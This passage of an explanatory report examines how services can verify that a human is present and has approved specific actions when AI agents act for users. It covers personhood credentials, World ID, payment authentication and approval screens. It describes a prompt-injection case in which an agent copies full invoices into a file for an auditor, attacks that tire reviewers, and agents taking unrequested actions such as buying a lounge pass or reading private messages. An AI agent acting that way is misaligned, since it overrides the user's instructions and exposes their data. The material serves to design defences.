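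These tokens don't show that a person is present. Cloudflare's *Privacy Pass* says Apple uses them to reduce CAPTCHAs automatically, so Ana doesn't have to do anything when a site requests one. An agent working in her browser could presumably benefit from them too.

### Limiting visits instead of proving presence

Mozilla argues that a site worried about bulk abuse needs to know that a visitor is below a rate limit, not whether the visitor is human. The limit has to depend on something hard to obtain in bulk, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an approved device. If each visitor could get ten tokens a day and a site required one token per new account, each visitor could create at most ten accounts a day.

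Tokens are hard to cancel once issued. A newer design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, instead gives the visitor a credential containing a counter. The site can check that the counter is above a threshold, and can raise it after good behaviour or lower it after bad, without learning its exact value or linking one visit to the next.

On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced a project with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify to build such a system, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). A service where Ana already has an account could vouch for her. Her browser would exchange that endorsement for a credential with a counter, and the rail company would learn only whether she was below its limit. Her agent could use the same credential, and its activity would count towards her limit, so the company could restrict the agent without first detecting it.

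Because the company can't see which service vouched for Ana, it can't give her more initial access when that service is a strict one. It has to set everyone's starting allowance to suit the least reliable service it accepts. Mozilla acknowledges that PACT still needs thorough privacy and security analysis, and that cautious sites might trust only a few endorsers, who would become new gatekeepers. *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026), published on the developer blog rud.is, makes that danger its main complaint.

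Anonymous limits also don't prevent all abuse. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft standard, acknowledges that such limits can't support lists of banned bots or audits of what a particular bot did. The rail company could slow down a reseller's thousands of searches without learning who the reseller was. If Ana had two phones, she might get two allowances. Limiting her to one would require a way to identify her as a distinct person, such as an iris scan at enrolment.

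### Face and liveness checks

A camera can give more direct evidence of a body. Face comparison tests whether two images, such as a selfie and a passport photo, show the same person. A liveness check tests whether the camera is filming a living person at that moment.

An attacker can try to defeat a camera-based check by holding a photo, a mask or a screen in front of the camera (a presentation attack). In an injection attack, the attacker instead feeds a prepared video into the software in place of the camera's output, often through a program that imitates a webcam. A printed photo may show a paper edge and a screen may reflect light, but an injected deepfake leaves no such traces because it never passes through the lens. The service therefore also needs evidence that the video came from a real camera, which device attestation can help provide.

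NIST's current guidelines, revised in 2025, cover both attacks when a service verifies someone's identity remotely by comparing faces. The service must use liveness detection, and the comparison may wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 attempts. That error rate doesn't cover attackers who use masks or deepfakes. The service must also guard against injection with technical measures, such as checking for virtual cameras, and analyze the submitted images for signs of manipulation. For logins, NIST accepts a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key. These rules are for US government services, so a European rail company could follow them but wouldn't have to.

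Google has also tried a check that needs only the visitor's hand. According to Google's *Hand gesture verification*, reCAPTCHA records one or more videos of the visitor making gestures and extracts the positions of 21 points on the hand. Google says it deletes the videos afterwards and doesn't link them to the visitor's identity. *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* (James, 2026) reports that testers beat the check with a stock photo in July 2026. One bypass doesn't show how often the check fails, but a still photo is about the simplest fake there is, and a check based on moving hands should have rejected it.

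### What happens after the check

Even a perfect check shows only that a person was present when it took place. Ana could log in with a passkey and a real fingerprint on approved hardware, then hand the session to her agent, just as she could after logging in with a password.

A gesture also can't show whether the person understood what they were agreeing to. W3C's definition of user consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, and it treats a touch or fingerprint as a common way to indicate consent. But the sensor registers Ana's finger whether or not she has read the screen.

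The company could ask Ana to use her passkey again just before payment. That would be better evidence that she was present for the purchase, but it wouldn't show that she had approved the ticket or the price unless her signature covered both.

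## Can people prove they are human without saying who they are?

Suppose the rail company sells a €20 spring fare, limited to one per customer. Ana has two phones and several email addresses, so she could open several accounts and touch a fingerprint sensor for each. Every login would show that a person was present, but the company wouldn't know it was the same person each time. It could ask for passports, but then it would hold thousands of passport numbers just to run a promotion. With a personhood credential, the company would learn only that a real person is claiming the fare and hasn't claimed it before.

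### The 2024 proposal

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such a credential would have to do. Its 32 authors, including DiResta, came from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities, and identity and cryptocurrency organisations. The paper draws on anonymous credentials, an idea from the 1980s, and on "proof of personhood", which blockchain communities developed to stop one person from voting under many names.

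The proposal has two requirements:

- An issuer gives each person at most one credential. It also limits the damage from theft or transfer, for example by making credentials expire.
- Each service knows the holder only by a pseudonym specific to that service. The issuer can't trace where people use their credentials, and services can't match their users with each other's, even if they all pool their records.

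To enrol, Ana shows the issuer evidence such as a passport, and the issuer checks that it hasn't already enrolled her. Her phone creates a key pair and keeps the private key, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones. The issuer can record that this passport number has been used without recording which key was registered with it. When a service later asks for proof, her phone proves that it holds the private key for one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one.

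This relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, which Adler and colleagues thought was the case in 2024. The service doesn't examine how Ana behaves, so an AI agent can't pass the check by imitating people better, as it can with a CAPTCHA. But the evidence used at enrolment has to trace back to something offline. An issuer that accepted only a selfie over the internet would be as vulnerable to deepfakes as any other service.

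If Ana loses her phone and the issuer kept no link between her and her key, it can't tell which key to cancel. If it gives her another anyway, she may end up with two. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates as a partial solution, since she would then wait only a short time for the old credential to expire. The issuer could instead store more information about her, but she would lose some privacy.

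### How a nullifier works

The company also needs a value that is the same if Ana returns for a second spring fare. This value, called a nullifier, serves much the same purpose as the identifiers that stop people from spending a digital coin twice.

Here is a version with very small numbers, where every result is the remainder after division by 23. Ana's phone generates a secret, *s* = 6, and calculates her public key as 5^*s*, which gives 8. The issuer puts 8 on its list. The rail company identifies its spring fare by the number 7, and a music site identifies its sign-up page by 10. Ana's nullifier for each is that number raised to the power of her secret. Ben, another customer, has the secret 9.

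| | Public key, 5^*s* | Nullifier for the spring fare, 7^*s* | Nullifier at the music site, 10^*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (*s* = 6) | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben (*s* = 9) | 11 | 15 | 20 |

If Ana claims the fare twice, the company sees 4 both times and refuses the second claim. If the company compares records with the music site, it has a 4 and the site has a 6, which don't reveal that both numbers belong to one person. Anyone could try every possible secret with numbers this small, so real systems use numbers large enough to make that impractical.

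Ana could still cheat by inventing a new secret. She therefore has to prove that her secret belongs to an enrolled person and that the nullifier comes from the same secret. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the secret. For Ana's public key, 8, and nullifier, 4, it could go like this:

1. Ana's phone picks a random number, 3, and sends 5^3 and 7^3, which are 10 and 21.
2. The company replies with a random challenge, 2.
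3. The phone multiplies the challenge by the secret, adds its random number and sends the result: 3 + 2 × 6 = 15.
4. The company checks that 5^15 equals 10 × 8^2 and that 7^15 equals 21 × 4^2. Both hold, with remainders of 19 and 14.

If Ana didn't know the secret, she would have to guess the challenge in advance to prepare numbers that pass. The random 3 keeps the company from working back from 15 to 6. But the company used her public key in step 4, so it knows which entry on the list is hers. A ring signature, one of the techniques that Adler and colleagues mention, extends the proof to the whole list, so the company learns that one of the keys fits but not which one.

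World ID, the best-known system of this kind, originally used a hash instead of powers. According to Worldcoin's *Protocol Internals*, it hashed the user's secret together with a public value for the site and the action. Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking* explains that a person gets the same nullifier each time they repeat an action and a different one for any other action. So the rail company could use one label for the spring fare and another for opening an account, and Ana's two nullifiers would look unrelated.

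### Enrolling in World ID

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded World, formerly called Worldcoin. To enrol, Ana would visit an Orb, a football-sized device that scans her face and irises. TokenPost reports that the system deletes the images immediately after processing and spreads anonymised fragments of data across a network, which checks that she hasn't enrolled before.

That check uses an iris code, a numerical summary of the pattern in the iris. In 2024 World announced that it was moving these codes to secure multi-party computation, which lets several computers compare codes while each holds only a piece that is meaningless alone. For example, the number 7 could be stored as 52 on one computer and −45 on another.

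Finding duplicates is much harder than checking a face against one passport, because the system has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. NIST allows one false match in 10,000 face comparisons. At that rate, comparing Ana with 18 million people would produce about 1,800 false matches, and the system would reject her. Even at one in a billion, it would wrongly reject nearly 2% of newcomers. An issuer of this size needs a very distinctive measurement, which is a good argument for using the iris rather than the face.

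### The 2026 redesign

The original World ID was tied to the device a person used at enrolment, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Version 4.0, announced on 17 April 2026, replaced this with an account, which Coinlive describes as a record in a public registry that can have several keys. Ana could add a key for her tablet, cancel the key on a stolen phone, and appoint a recovery agent in case she loses her keys.

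If each key produced its own nullifiers, Ana could claim a spring fare with every device. World's published code avoids this by deriving them from her registry entry number, which stays the same when her keys change. But if the nullifier were just a hash of that number and the name of the fare, anyone could hash all 18 million entry numbers with the same name and find the one that matched.

World therefore has a group of computers, called nodes, add their own secret to the calculation using an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF). *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes the steps for nullifiers based on ordinary account names. Nobody can test guesses at an account name without the node's help, and the node never sees the name because the user's device hides it first, as with the blind signature in Privacy Pass.

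Ana's privacy therefore depends partly on the nodes. If they combined their secrets and worked with two websites, they could in principle calculate every account's nullifier on both sites and see which visits came from the same person. Adler and colleagues ask for a system that withstands collusion between issuers and services, so it matters who runs the nodes and how independent they are.

### One account per person with one-time nullifiers

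World also advertises "one-time-use nullifiers". According to the code documentation, docs.rs' *world-id-primitives 0.8.0*, a nullifier is derived from the user, the site and the action. Ana is supposed to use it once, but she would get the same value if she tried the action again, so the site could recognise the duplicate.

Returning customers need something else, which docs.rs' *world-id-primitives 0.9.0* calls a session. A site that allows one account per person could combine the two as follows:

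1. When Ana signs up, the site requests a proof for the action "open an account". It stores the nullifier and creates the account.
2. Her app also creates a session ID, which the site saves with the account.
3. When she returns, the site sends the session ID to her app, which proves that the same World ID is behind it. This proof contains a new random value each time.
4. If she tries to open a second account, the action is the same as in step 1. The nullifier is therefore the same too, and the site refuses.

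According to the documentation, the random value in step 3, the "session nullifier", does not establish that each visitor is a different person. A site that counted people by these values would count Ana as a new person at every visit. Changing the action's label in step 1 would cause a similar problem, because everyone could then sign up again.

A site can also keep the nullifier after closing an account, so that a banned person can't simply open another. The anonymous rate limits in the previous section can't support such a ban. Keeping the nullifier also makes a mistaken ban harder to escape, and Adler and colleagues stress that people must be able to find and understand a service's rules beforehand.

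### How many people use World ID?

World says more than 18 million people in 160 countries have verified at an Orb, up from 12 million a year earlier, according to UC Today's *What If You Weren't Actually There?*. In July 2024, World announced 6 million sign-ups. Still, 18 million is only about one person in 450 worldwide, so a rail company that required a World ID would turn away nearly all its customers.

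World's usage figures conflict. Its April 2026 announcement reported more than 450 million uses, while UC Today's account of the same launch attributes a figure of over 150 million to the company. The average would be 25 uses per verified person at the higher figure and about eight at the lower. Neither figure measures how many people are regular users, and Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up.

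Tinder's use is close to the original idea. After a pilot in Japan, the dating app extended World ID to selected markets, including the United States, in April 2026. A user verifies at an Orb, connects their Tinder account, and gets a badge and five free "Boosts" that make the profile more prominent. The badge is evidence that a person enrolled and linked the account, but that person could still let an AI agent write the messages.

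Zoom's check goes further and tests whether the expected person is on the call. It compares a signed image from the Orb, a live selfie on the participant's device and the video that others in the meeting see, and all three must match. It doesn't analyse the sound. The comparison needs a face image from enrolment, so a copy must remain after the Orb deletes its own, presumably on the user's phone.

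Financial companies are interested in the same protection against deepfakes. Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are adopting the technology and will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff, according to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026). Enrolment at work suits an employer, which already knows its employees' names and can require them to enrol. It doesn't show that bank customers would accept an iris scan.

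World also offers musicians a way to reserve concert tickets for verified people, and Thirty Seconds to Mars plans to use it for part of its 2027 tour. The band faces the same problem as the rail company with its spring fare.

### Regulators

Unlike a stolen password, an iris can't be replaced. By August 2024 several jurisdictions had investigated World, and some governments had restricted its data collection on the grounds that it broke local law. Adler and colleagues note that some of these restrictions were later lifted. UC Today reports that Spain's data protection authority has since issued a formal warning under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Such a warning is not a fine or a ban. UC Today considers the Orb the biggest obstacle to wide use by businesses, because they would have to ask staff and business partners to scan their irises on another company's hardware.

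Splitting up the iris codes reduces what a thief could steal from any one computer. It doesn't settle the legal questions of whether people freely agreed to the scan, especially if they received something in return, or whether they can have their data erased. Erasure is a particular problem for this kind of system because if World deleted every trace of Ana's iris, it couldn't recognise her when she came back for a second credential.

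### Other ways to issue a credential

A government could issue personhood credentials to everyone with a tax number or passport. It already has ways to detect duplicates, and nobody would need an Orb. British Columbia issues a similar "Person Credential". Private issuers can also build on official documents, because many passports contain a chip with data signed by the state. Ana's phone could read the chip and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the passport is genuine without revealing her name. People with two nationalities might still get two credentials, and a government might be able to force websites to hand over their records.

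In a vouching scheme, a group starts with some people it trusts, perhaps because they met in person, and admits anyone whom enough of them vouch for. It doesn't require documents or body scans. Vouching is reasonable evidence that Ana exists, but weaker evidence that she has only one credential, since her colleagues and her choir could each vouch for her under a different name. These schemes have also stayed small. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand.

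An issuer could also combine several sources into a score. Adler and colleagues suggest supplementing vouching with signals such as consistent location, payment patterns and device use. Ana might pass with an old phone number, a bank account and two vouchers, though none of these would be enough alone. This gives people without a passport more ways to qualify. But someone who can buy phone numbers and old accounts can also get a good score, and the issuer needs to know much more about Ana than it would from checking a single document.

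### Lending, selling and coercion

An enrolled person can let someone else use the credential. DiResta expects people to sell and rent out accounts, and Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify one account after another and pass them to AI agents.

Their main reply is that a limit per person makes this expensive. Suppose a forum allows one account per credential and someone wants 10,000 accounts. They would need 10,000 cooperating people, which would cost €100,000 at €10 each. Most spammers couldn't recover that much, though somebody trying to influence a public consultation might pay it, or manage with a few hundred accounts. Sellers also lose the chance to have their own account, because once Ana's nullifier is attached to a stranger's account on the forum, she can't open one there herself.

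How well this works would depend on the actual price, and the existing trade in fake accounts is poorly measured. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market for account registration was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

World's redesign could raise or lower the price of someone else's World ID. Account recovery makes buying one risky, since the seller could take it back. Allowing several keys per ID makes lending easier, because Ana could add a key on someone else's device and keep her own. A service could ask for a fresh selfie that matches the Orb image, as Zoom does, which would require the seller to be available at every check. But the seller could agree to do that for a fee, and frequent face checks would make the credential feel much less anonymous.

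Coercion is harder to deal with. An employer, a trafficker or a violent partner could force someone to enrol and then keep the phone, or make them look into the camera whenever a selfie is needed. Recovery helps only once the victim is free to ask for it. Limiting each person to one credential at least restricts what an abuser can get from each victim.

### People who can't get a credential

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues. Credentials based on government records would leave many of them out, and refugees may lose access when they move. Nearly everyone has some usable biometric, so scanning could reach more people, but error rates can differ between groups and people need a scanner nearby. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads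 in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that the full "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb.

World also has a "Selfie Check" that is easier to obtain and meant for less sensitive uses. It gives less assurance that each user is a different person, because faces are a poor way to find duplicates among millions of people.

Adler and colleagues recommend keeping credentials optional where possible, using them to unlock extra features rather than basic service, and providing another way to access anything essential. That would help, but optional credentials can still put pressure on people. If most accounts in a discussion have one, readers may dismiss the rest as bots. A hostile government could exploit this by denying credentials to dissidents.

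User research has not reached the people most at risk of exclusion. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2024 proposal, is based on 23 interviews from October 2024 about how people perceive these credentials and what they would prefer. The study lists ten participants from the United States and twelve from the EU and UK, which leaves one unaccounted for. Of the participants, 87% had a bachelor's degree, 65% had a background in technology, and all already used services that had asked them to verify their personhood. Interviews with this group can show which designs confuse even experienced users, but not what happens to someone with no passport or smartphone.

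### The issuer's power

The issuer decides who counts as a person, and websites have to trust its decisions. A dishonest issuer could add a thousand keys for people who don't exist, and outsiders would find it hard to notice because the system hides who is behind each key. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits, open-source software and oversight of issuers.

World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable". Outsiders can examine the cryptography in the published code, but it's harder for them to confirm that a particular Orb runs that code and contains no hidden components. Adler and colleagues write that publishing the hardware design doesn't fully solve this problem.

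World also has a cryptocurrency, WLD, and in July 2026 its foundation raised $52 million in a token sale led by the investment firm Pantera Capital (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). Investors who profit when the network grows have a reason to want more people enrolled, while websites need the issuer to turn away doubtful applicants. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that World has relaxed its checks.

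Websites gain power too, because a malicious site could accept Ana's anonymous proof and then ask her to upload her passport to "renew" it. *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) studied an on-screen assistant that could protect users of the planned European identity wallet. When a website requests a credential, the assistant shows expert recommendations, other users' opinions or both. The 1,024 participants, recruited online, decided whether to share credentials with websites in invented scenarios. Their decisions can help compare designs, but people may be less careful when they want to finish a real booking.

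### One credential per issuer

Having several issuers makes each less powerful, since Ana can go elsewhere if she distrusts one or if it rejects her. But it also weakens the limit, because if the rail company accepts credentials from three issuers, Ana can enrol with each and buy three spring fares. Her nullifiers won't match, because each comes from a different credential.

Adler and colleagues deliberately accept a small, bounded number of credentials per person rather than a single worldwide issuer that everyone must use. This is a sensible compromise for many purposes. In 2017 bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US consultation on internet regulation. With a limit of three comments per person, that would have taken millions of participants. In a binding vote, though, letting each person vote three times would be unacceptable.

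A service can make it harder for one person to get several credentials by choosing issuers whose members don't overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same document could also check with each other whether someone has already used it, if they can do so without exposing the person. Neither method works well across different kinds of evidence. If one issuer identifies Ana by her passport and another by her iris, they have nothing to compare unless one of them collects the other's data, and Ana may have chosen the passport to avoid having her eyes scanned.

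## How can a service check that a person approved a particular action?

If Ana logs in with her passkey and presents a personhood credential at 9 a.m., and her agent finds the €138 ticket at 11 a.m., neither check can show that she agreed to buy it.

Ana's approval of the purchase itself is good evidence only under three conditions. She has to see the true details, not a version that her agent or an attacker has altered. Her approval has to apply only to those details, so that nobody can attach it to another purchase. It also has to work only once, or the agent could use it to buy the ticket twice. A "Buy now" button on the company's page isn't enough, because an agent working in her browser can press it without showing her anything.

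### Strong customer authentication and dynamic linking

European payment law has required something close to this since 2019. Under strong customer authentication, a payer has to provide at least two of three things: something only they know (a PIN), something only they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). For remote payments there is a further requirement, called dynamic linking, which ties the authentication to a specific amount and a specific payee. If Ana pays by card, it could work like this:

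1. The rail company sends Ana's bank its name and the amount, €138.
2. The bank's app on her phone shows her both.
3. She approves with her fingerprint.
4. The app calculates an authentication code from the amount, the payee and a one-time number.
5. The bank calculates the code again from the payment it is about to make. If the two codes match, it pays the company and marks the one-time number as used.

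The code could be MAC(*k*, amount ‖ payee ‖ *n*), where *k* is a secret key that the app shares with the bank and *n* is the one-time number. A MAC (message authentication code) is a kind of hash that nobody can calculate without the key. If the agent raises the amount to €180 after Ana approves, or a fraudster changes the payee, the bank calculates a code that doesn't match the app's and refuses the payment. Banks can choose another method, but any change to the amount or payee must make the code invalid.

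The code doesn't have to cover what Ana is buying. A code that leaves this out would still match if the agent switched to a €138 ticket for the wrong week or, on a site that sells many kinds of goods, to anything else at that price.

Some payments also don't need an approval. The current rules let banks skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30, within a limit on the running total or the number of payments. They also allow exemptions for payments of up to €500 that look low-risk, if the payment provider's fraud rate is low enough. Ana's €138 payment could qualify for this second exemption, so the rail company can't treat a successful card payment as proof that she approved it.

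The European Banking Authority's *E-mail alert December 15, 2025* (2025) summarises a joint report with the European Central Bank. According to the report, the requirement has helped to reduce fraud, although fraudsters are adapting. The report's data cover 2022 to 2024, so they provide little evidence about purchases by customers' own AI agents.

### The replacement rules

The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Parliament still has to hold its second reading before the regulation can be signed and published. The chair of the responsible committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unamended. Mondaq reports that the regulation would apply 21 months after it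 enters into force. If it is published in January 2027, it would therefore apply from around November 2028.

The compromise text from the Council of the EU keeps dynamic linking, and its article on strong authentication doesn't mention AI agents. The article requires strong authentication when a payer places an electronic payment order. It exempts payments that the seller initiates without the payer's involvement, such as subscription charges, but an agent that buys a ticket for Ana acts for the buyer. Another exemption covers repeated bank transfers at the payee's request, on terms the payer has agreed to using strong authentication, which suits an electricity bill better than a single rail ticket. The European Banking Authority has a year after the regulation enters into force to draft further exemptions based on criteria such as fraud risk, amount and recurrence, which could make some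 agent payments easier.

The UK government plans to revoke its regulations on strong authentication so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can set rules based on outcomes. Its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) says the detailed authentication standards reduced fraud but made paying more burdensome. The consultation also asks about authentication, consent and liability when AI agents make payments, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026). Payment Expert (2026) reported that the FCA had already said in March that it would consider whether agent payments need new regulation.

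Lawyers at Pinsent Masons argue that strong customer authentication was designed for payments that people initiate and doesn't suit agents making many transactions. The objection is fair if Ana wants her agent to make twenty small purchases in an afternoon, but approving one €138 ticket on her phone is little trouble.

### Step-up authentication

Services can also ask for fresh proof when no payment is involved. In step-up authentication, an ordinary login is enough for ordinary actions, and the service asks for something stronger or more recent before a risky one. A 2023 internet standard defines how this works with access tokens. Suppose Ana's agent tries to change the email address on her rail account:

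1. The agent sends the request with its current token.
2. The company refuses and states what it needs, for example a fingerprint login within the last five minutes.
3. The agent's software sends Ana to her login provider with those requirements.
4. Ana authenticates, and the provider issues a new token that records how and when she did so.
5. The software repeats the request with the new token, and the company checks the record.

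The new token shows that Ana authenticated recently, but it doesn't record what she thought she was approving. Unless the company adds a further check, the agent can use the token for anything within its scope until it expires.

### Asking for approval on a separate device

Ana may be in a meeting while her agent works. The OpenID Foundation, which develops widely used login standards, has a protocol for reaching her on her phone. It is called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). "Backchannel" means that the servers contact each other directly instead of through her browser.

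1. The rail company sends Ana's login provider a request that identifies her, describes the access it wants and may include a short message.
2. The provider replies with a request number and an expiry time.
3. The provider notifies Ana's phone, where she approves or refuses.
4. The company asks the provider at intervals whether she has decided, or waits for the provider to notify it.
5. If she approves, the provider issues a token and the company completes the booking. If she refuses or the request expires, it doesn't.

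The short message is meant to help a person match two screens. For example, a shop's till and the customer's phone might both show "K7P4". When an agent shops for Ana on its own, she has no second screen to compare, so her phone has to show the purchase details.

The company can supply these in a structured request. Another 2023 standard, Rich Authorization Requests, allows named fields where an ordinary scope might just say "book tickets":

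```
{
  "type": "rail_ticket_purchase",
  "payee": "Example Rail",
  "amount": "138.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "outbound": "2027-03-08 09:14",
  "return": "2027-03-12 17:40",
  "refundable": false,
  "order": "K7P4"
}
```

The provider shows Ana these fields and attaches them to the token. The company then compares them with the order and refuses it if they don't match. Ana can now see that the ticket is non-refundable, which the bank's prompt might not have shown. The standard doesn't make the token single-use, so the company also has to mark order K7P4 as complete and reject it if it is submitted again.

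None of this helps if the agent can press "Approve" on Ana's phone. Loosemore points out that some agents work inside phone apps or use the operating system's own permissions. Requiring a fingerprint makes it harder for an agent to approve the action itself. Some customers don't have a suitable phone, and the new EU text would bar banks from making strong authentication depend on one unless the customer has chosen an app-only service.

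### Which actions should need approval?

Asking Ana about everything would waste her time and probably make her less attentive. A service can weigh the interruption against the loss it expects to prevent by asking. If *p* is the chance that she doesn't want the action, *L* is the loss she couldn't recover and *d* is the chance that she would notice the problem, the expected benefit of asking is *p* × *L* × *d*.

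Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent has picked the wrong €138 ticket, and Ana would notice the mistake half the time if asked. If the ticket is non-refundable, asking her saves €1.38 on average, which is probably worth a few seconds. If she could cancel for a €5 fee, asking her saves 5 cents.

The potential loss, *L*, is greater when an action has a high value or can't be reversed. The probability of a mistake or fraud, *p*, is greater when the action is unusual for that person. For example, a first payment to an unfamiliar account is more likely to be a mistake or fraud than the tenth payment to a landlord. It is harder to put a monetary value on the loss when the action involves sensitive information. Sending someone's medical records to the wrong person costs no money directly, but the disclosure can't be undone.

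Loosemore recommends spending caps, fresh confirmation for unusual or irreversible actions, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. A bank could turn this into the following policy, where the amounts are only examples:

| Request | Fresh approval | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| View a balance | No | Record of the access |
| Pay a familiar payee up to €30, with no more than €100 in total since the last approval | No | Immediate receipt |
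| Pay a larger amount, or pay someone new | Yes, showing the amount and payee | Immediate receipt |
| Pay someone new more than €1,000 | Yes, showing the amount and payee | One-day wait, if the customer has chosen this setting |
| Raise a spending limit, or change a password or phone number | Yes, showing the old and new settings where possible | Notice to the previous contact details |

The €100 total stops an agent from splitting a €138 payment into five payments of €27.60. The notice goes to the old phone number because a thief who had just changed the number would receive anything the bank sent to the new one. The last row also follows the new EU text, which requires strong authentication for these changes because they can lead to fraud.

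The bank should apply the policy to every session, since it often can't tell whether Ana or an agent is clicking. A benefits office could similarly let an agent save a draft without approval, ask the claimant to approve a summary before submission, and require fresh approval to change the account that receives the money. Loosemore doesn't know whether methods from payments will work as well for benefits or health. A claimant may need to check several pages of answers, rather than one line with an amount and a payee.

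### Do people read what they approve?

The best evidence on how carefully people review approval requests comes from people supervising AI agents on their computers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

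Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review the default, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in the experiment. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Even so, 13.6% is a very poor result for a clearly dangerous command. If Ana noticed only 13.6% of wrong tickets, asking her about the non-refundable one would save €0.38 on average instead of €1.38.

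Some people turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. Of these, 80 involved actions that had been approved automatically, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do to the files. An attacker can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

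Better information helps people decide whether to approve an agent's request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse such requests. Each person used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note containing a prompt injection (text that causes an agent to follow someone else's instructions) and copies the full invoices into a file. It then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user would need to see the earlier steps to notice the problem.

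| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The fourth screen showed the reviewer that the attachment had been built from raw invoice rows, but the reviewer still had to compare this with the instructions. Its advantage over the log is uncertain, because only 20 people used each screen and the data are compatible with no improvement. The overall drop in the share of unsafe requests approved, from 55% to 24%, is more convincing. But people still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests on the best screen, and half of all requests in the study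 were unsafe. They might be less alert when almost every request is safe.

For Ana, this suggests showing her instruction ("return ticket, this week, at most €150") next to the agent's choice, with a plain statement that she can't get her money back. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a bias in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Showing Ana's instruction first may also help with this bias.

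Showing people fewer approval prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent's 18 actions over a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, another decided only on those that an automated reviewer referred to them, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

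The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions it was asked about. People who decided on everything approved 40.3%, and those helped by the automated reviewer approved 46.1%. Of the 140 rules people wrote, 114 simply told the agent to ask. Yan's study doesn't establish why the rules group then approved so many actions. Some of the unrequested actions may have been welcome, since most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The researcher also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, and nobody was spending real money.

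### Can people approve every action?

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that as agents spread, people will face thousands of requests and start approving them by reflex. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took about 33 seconds per decision on the best screen, so a hundred decisions a day would take about 55 minutes. Giving an agent broad permission in advance avoids these repeated requests, but South points out that it conflicts with least privilege, the principle that software should have only the access its task requires.

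One response is to batch decisions. Ana could approve a whole trip, including the train, hotel and museum tickets, instead of each booking. People seem to engage more with plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though many of those rejections may just be requests for a change. The approval has to cover every item in the batch. Current EU rules tie the code for a batch of payments to the total and the payees. A code tied only to those would still match if software moved €50 from the hotel's payment to the museum's.

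Instead of asking for approval, a service can tell the person what it is about to do and give them time to object. This works for closing an account but not for buying a ticket for a train that leaves in an hour, and it fails if Ana doesn't read the message. UK payment firms can hold some payments for up to 72 hours, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked the customer into paying.

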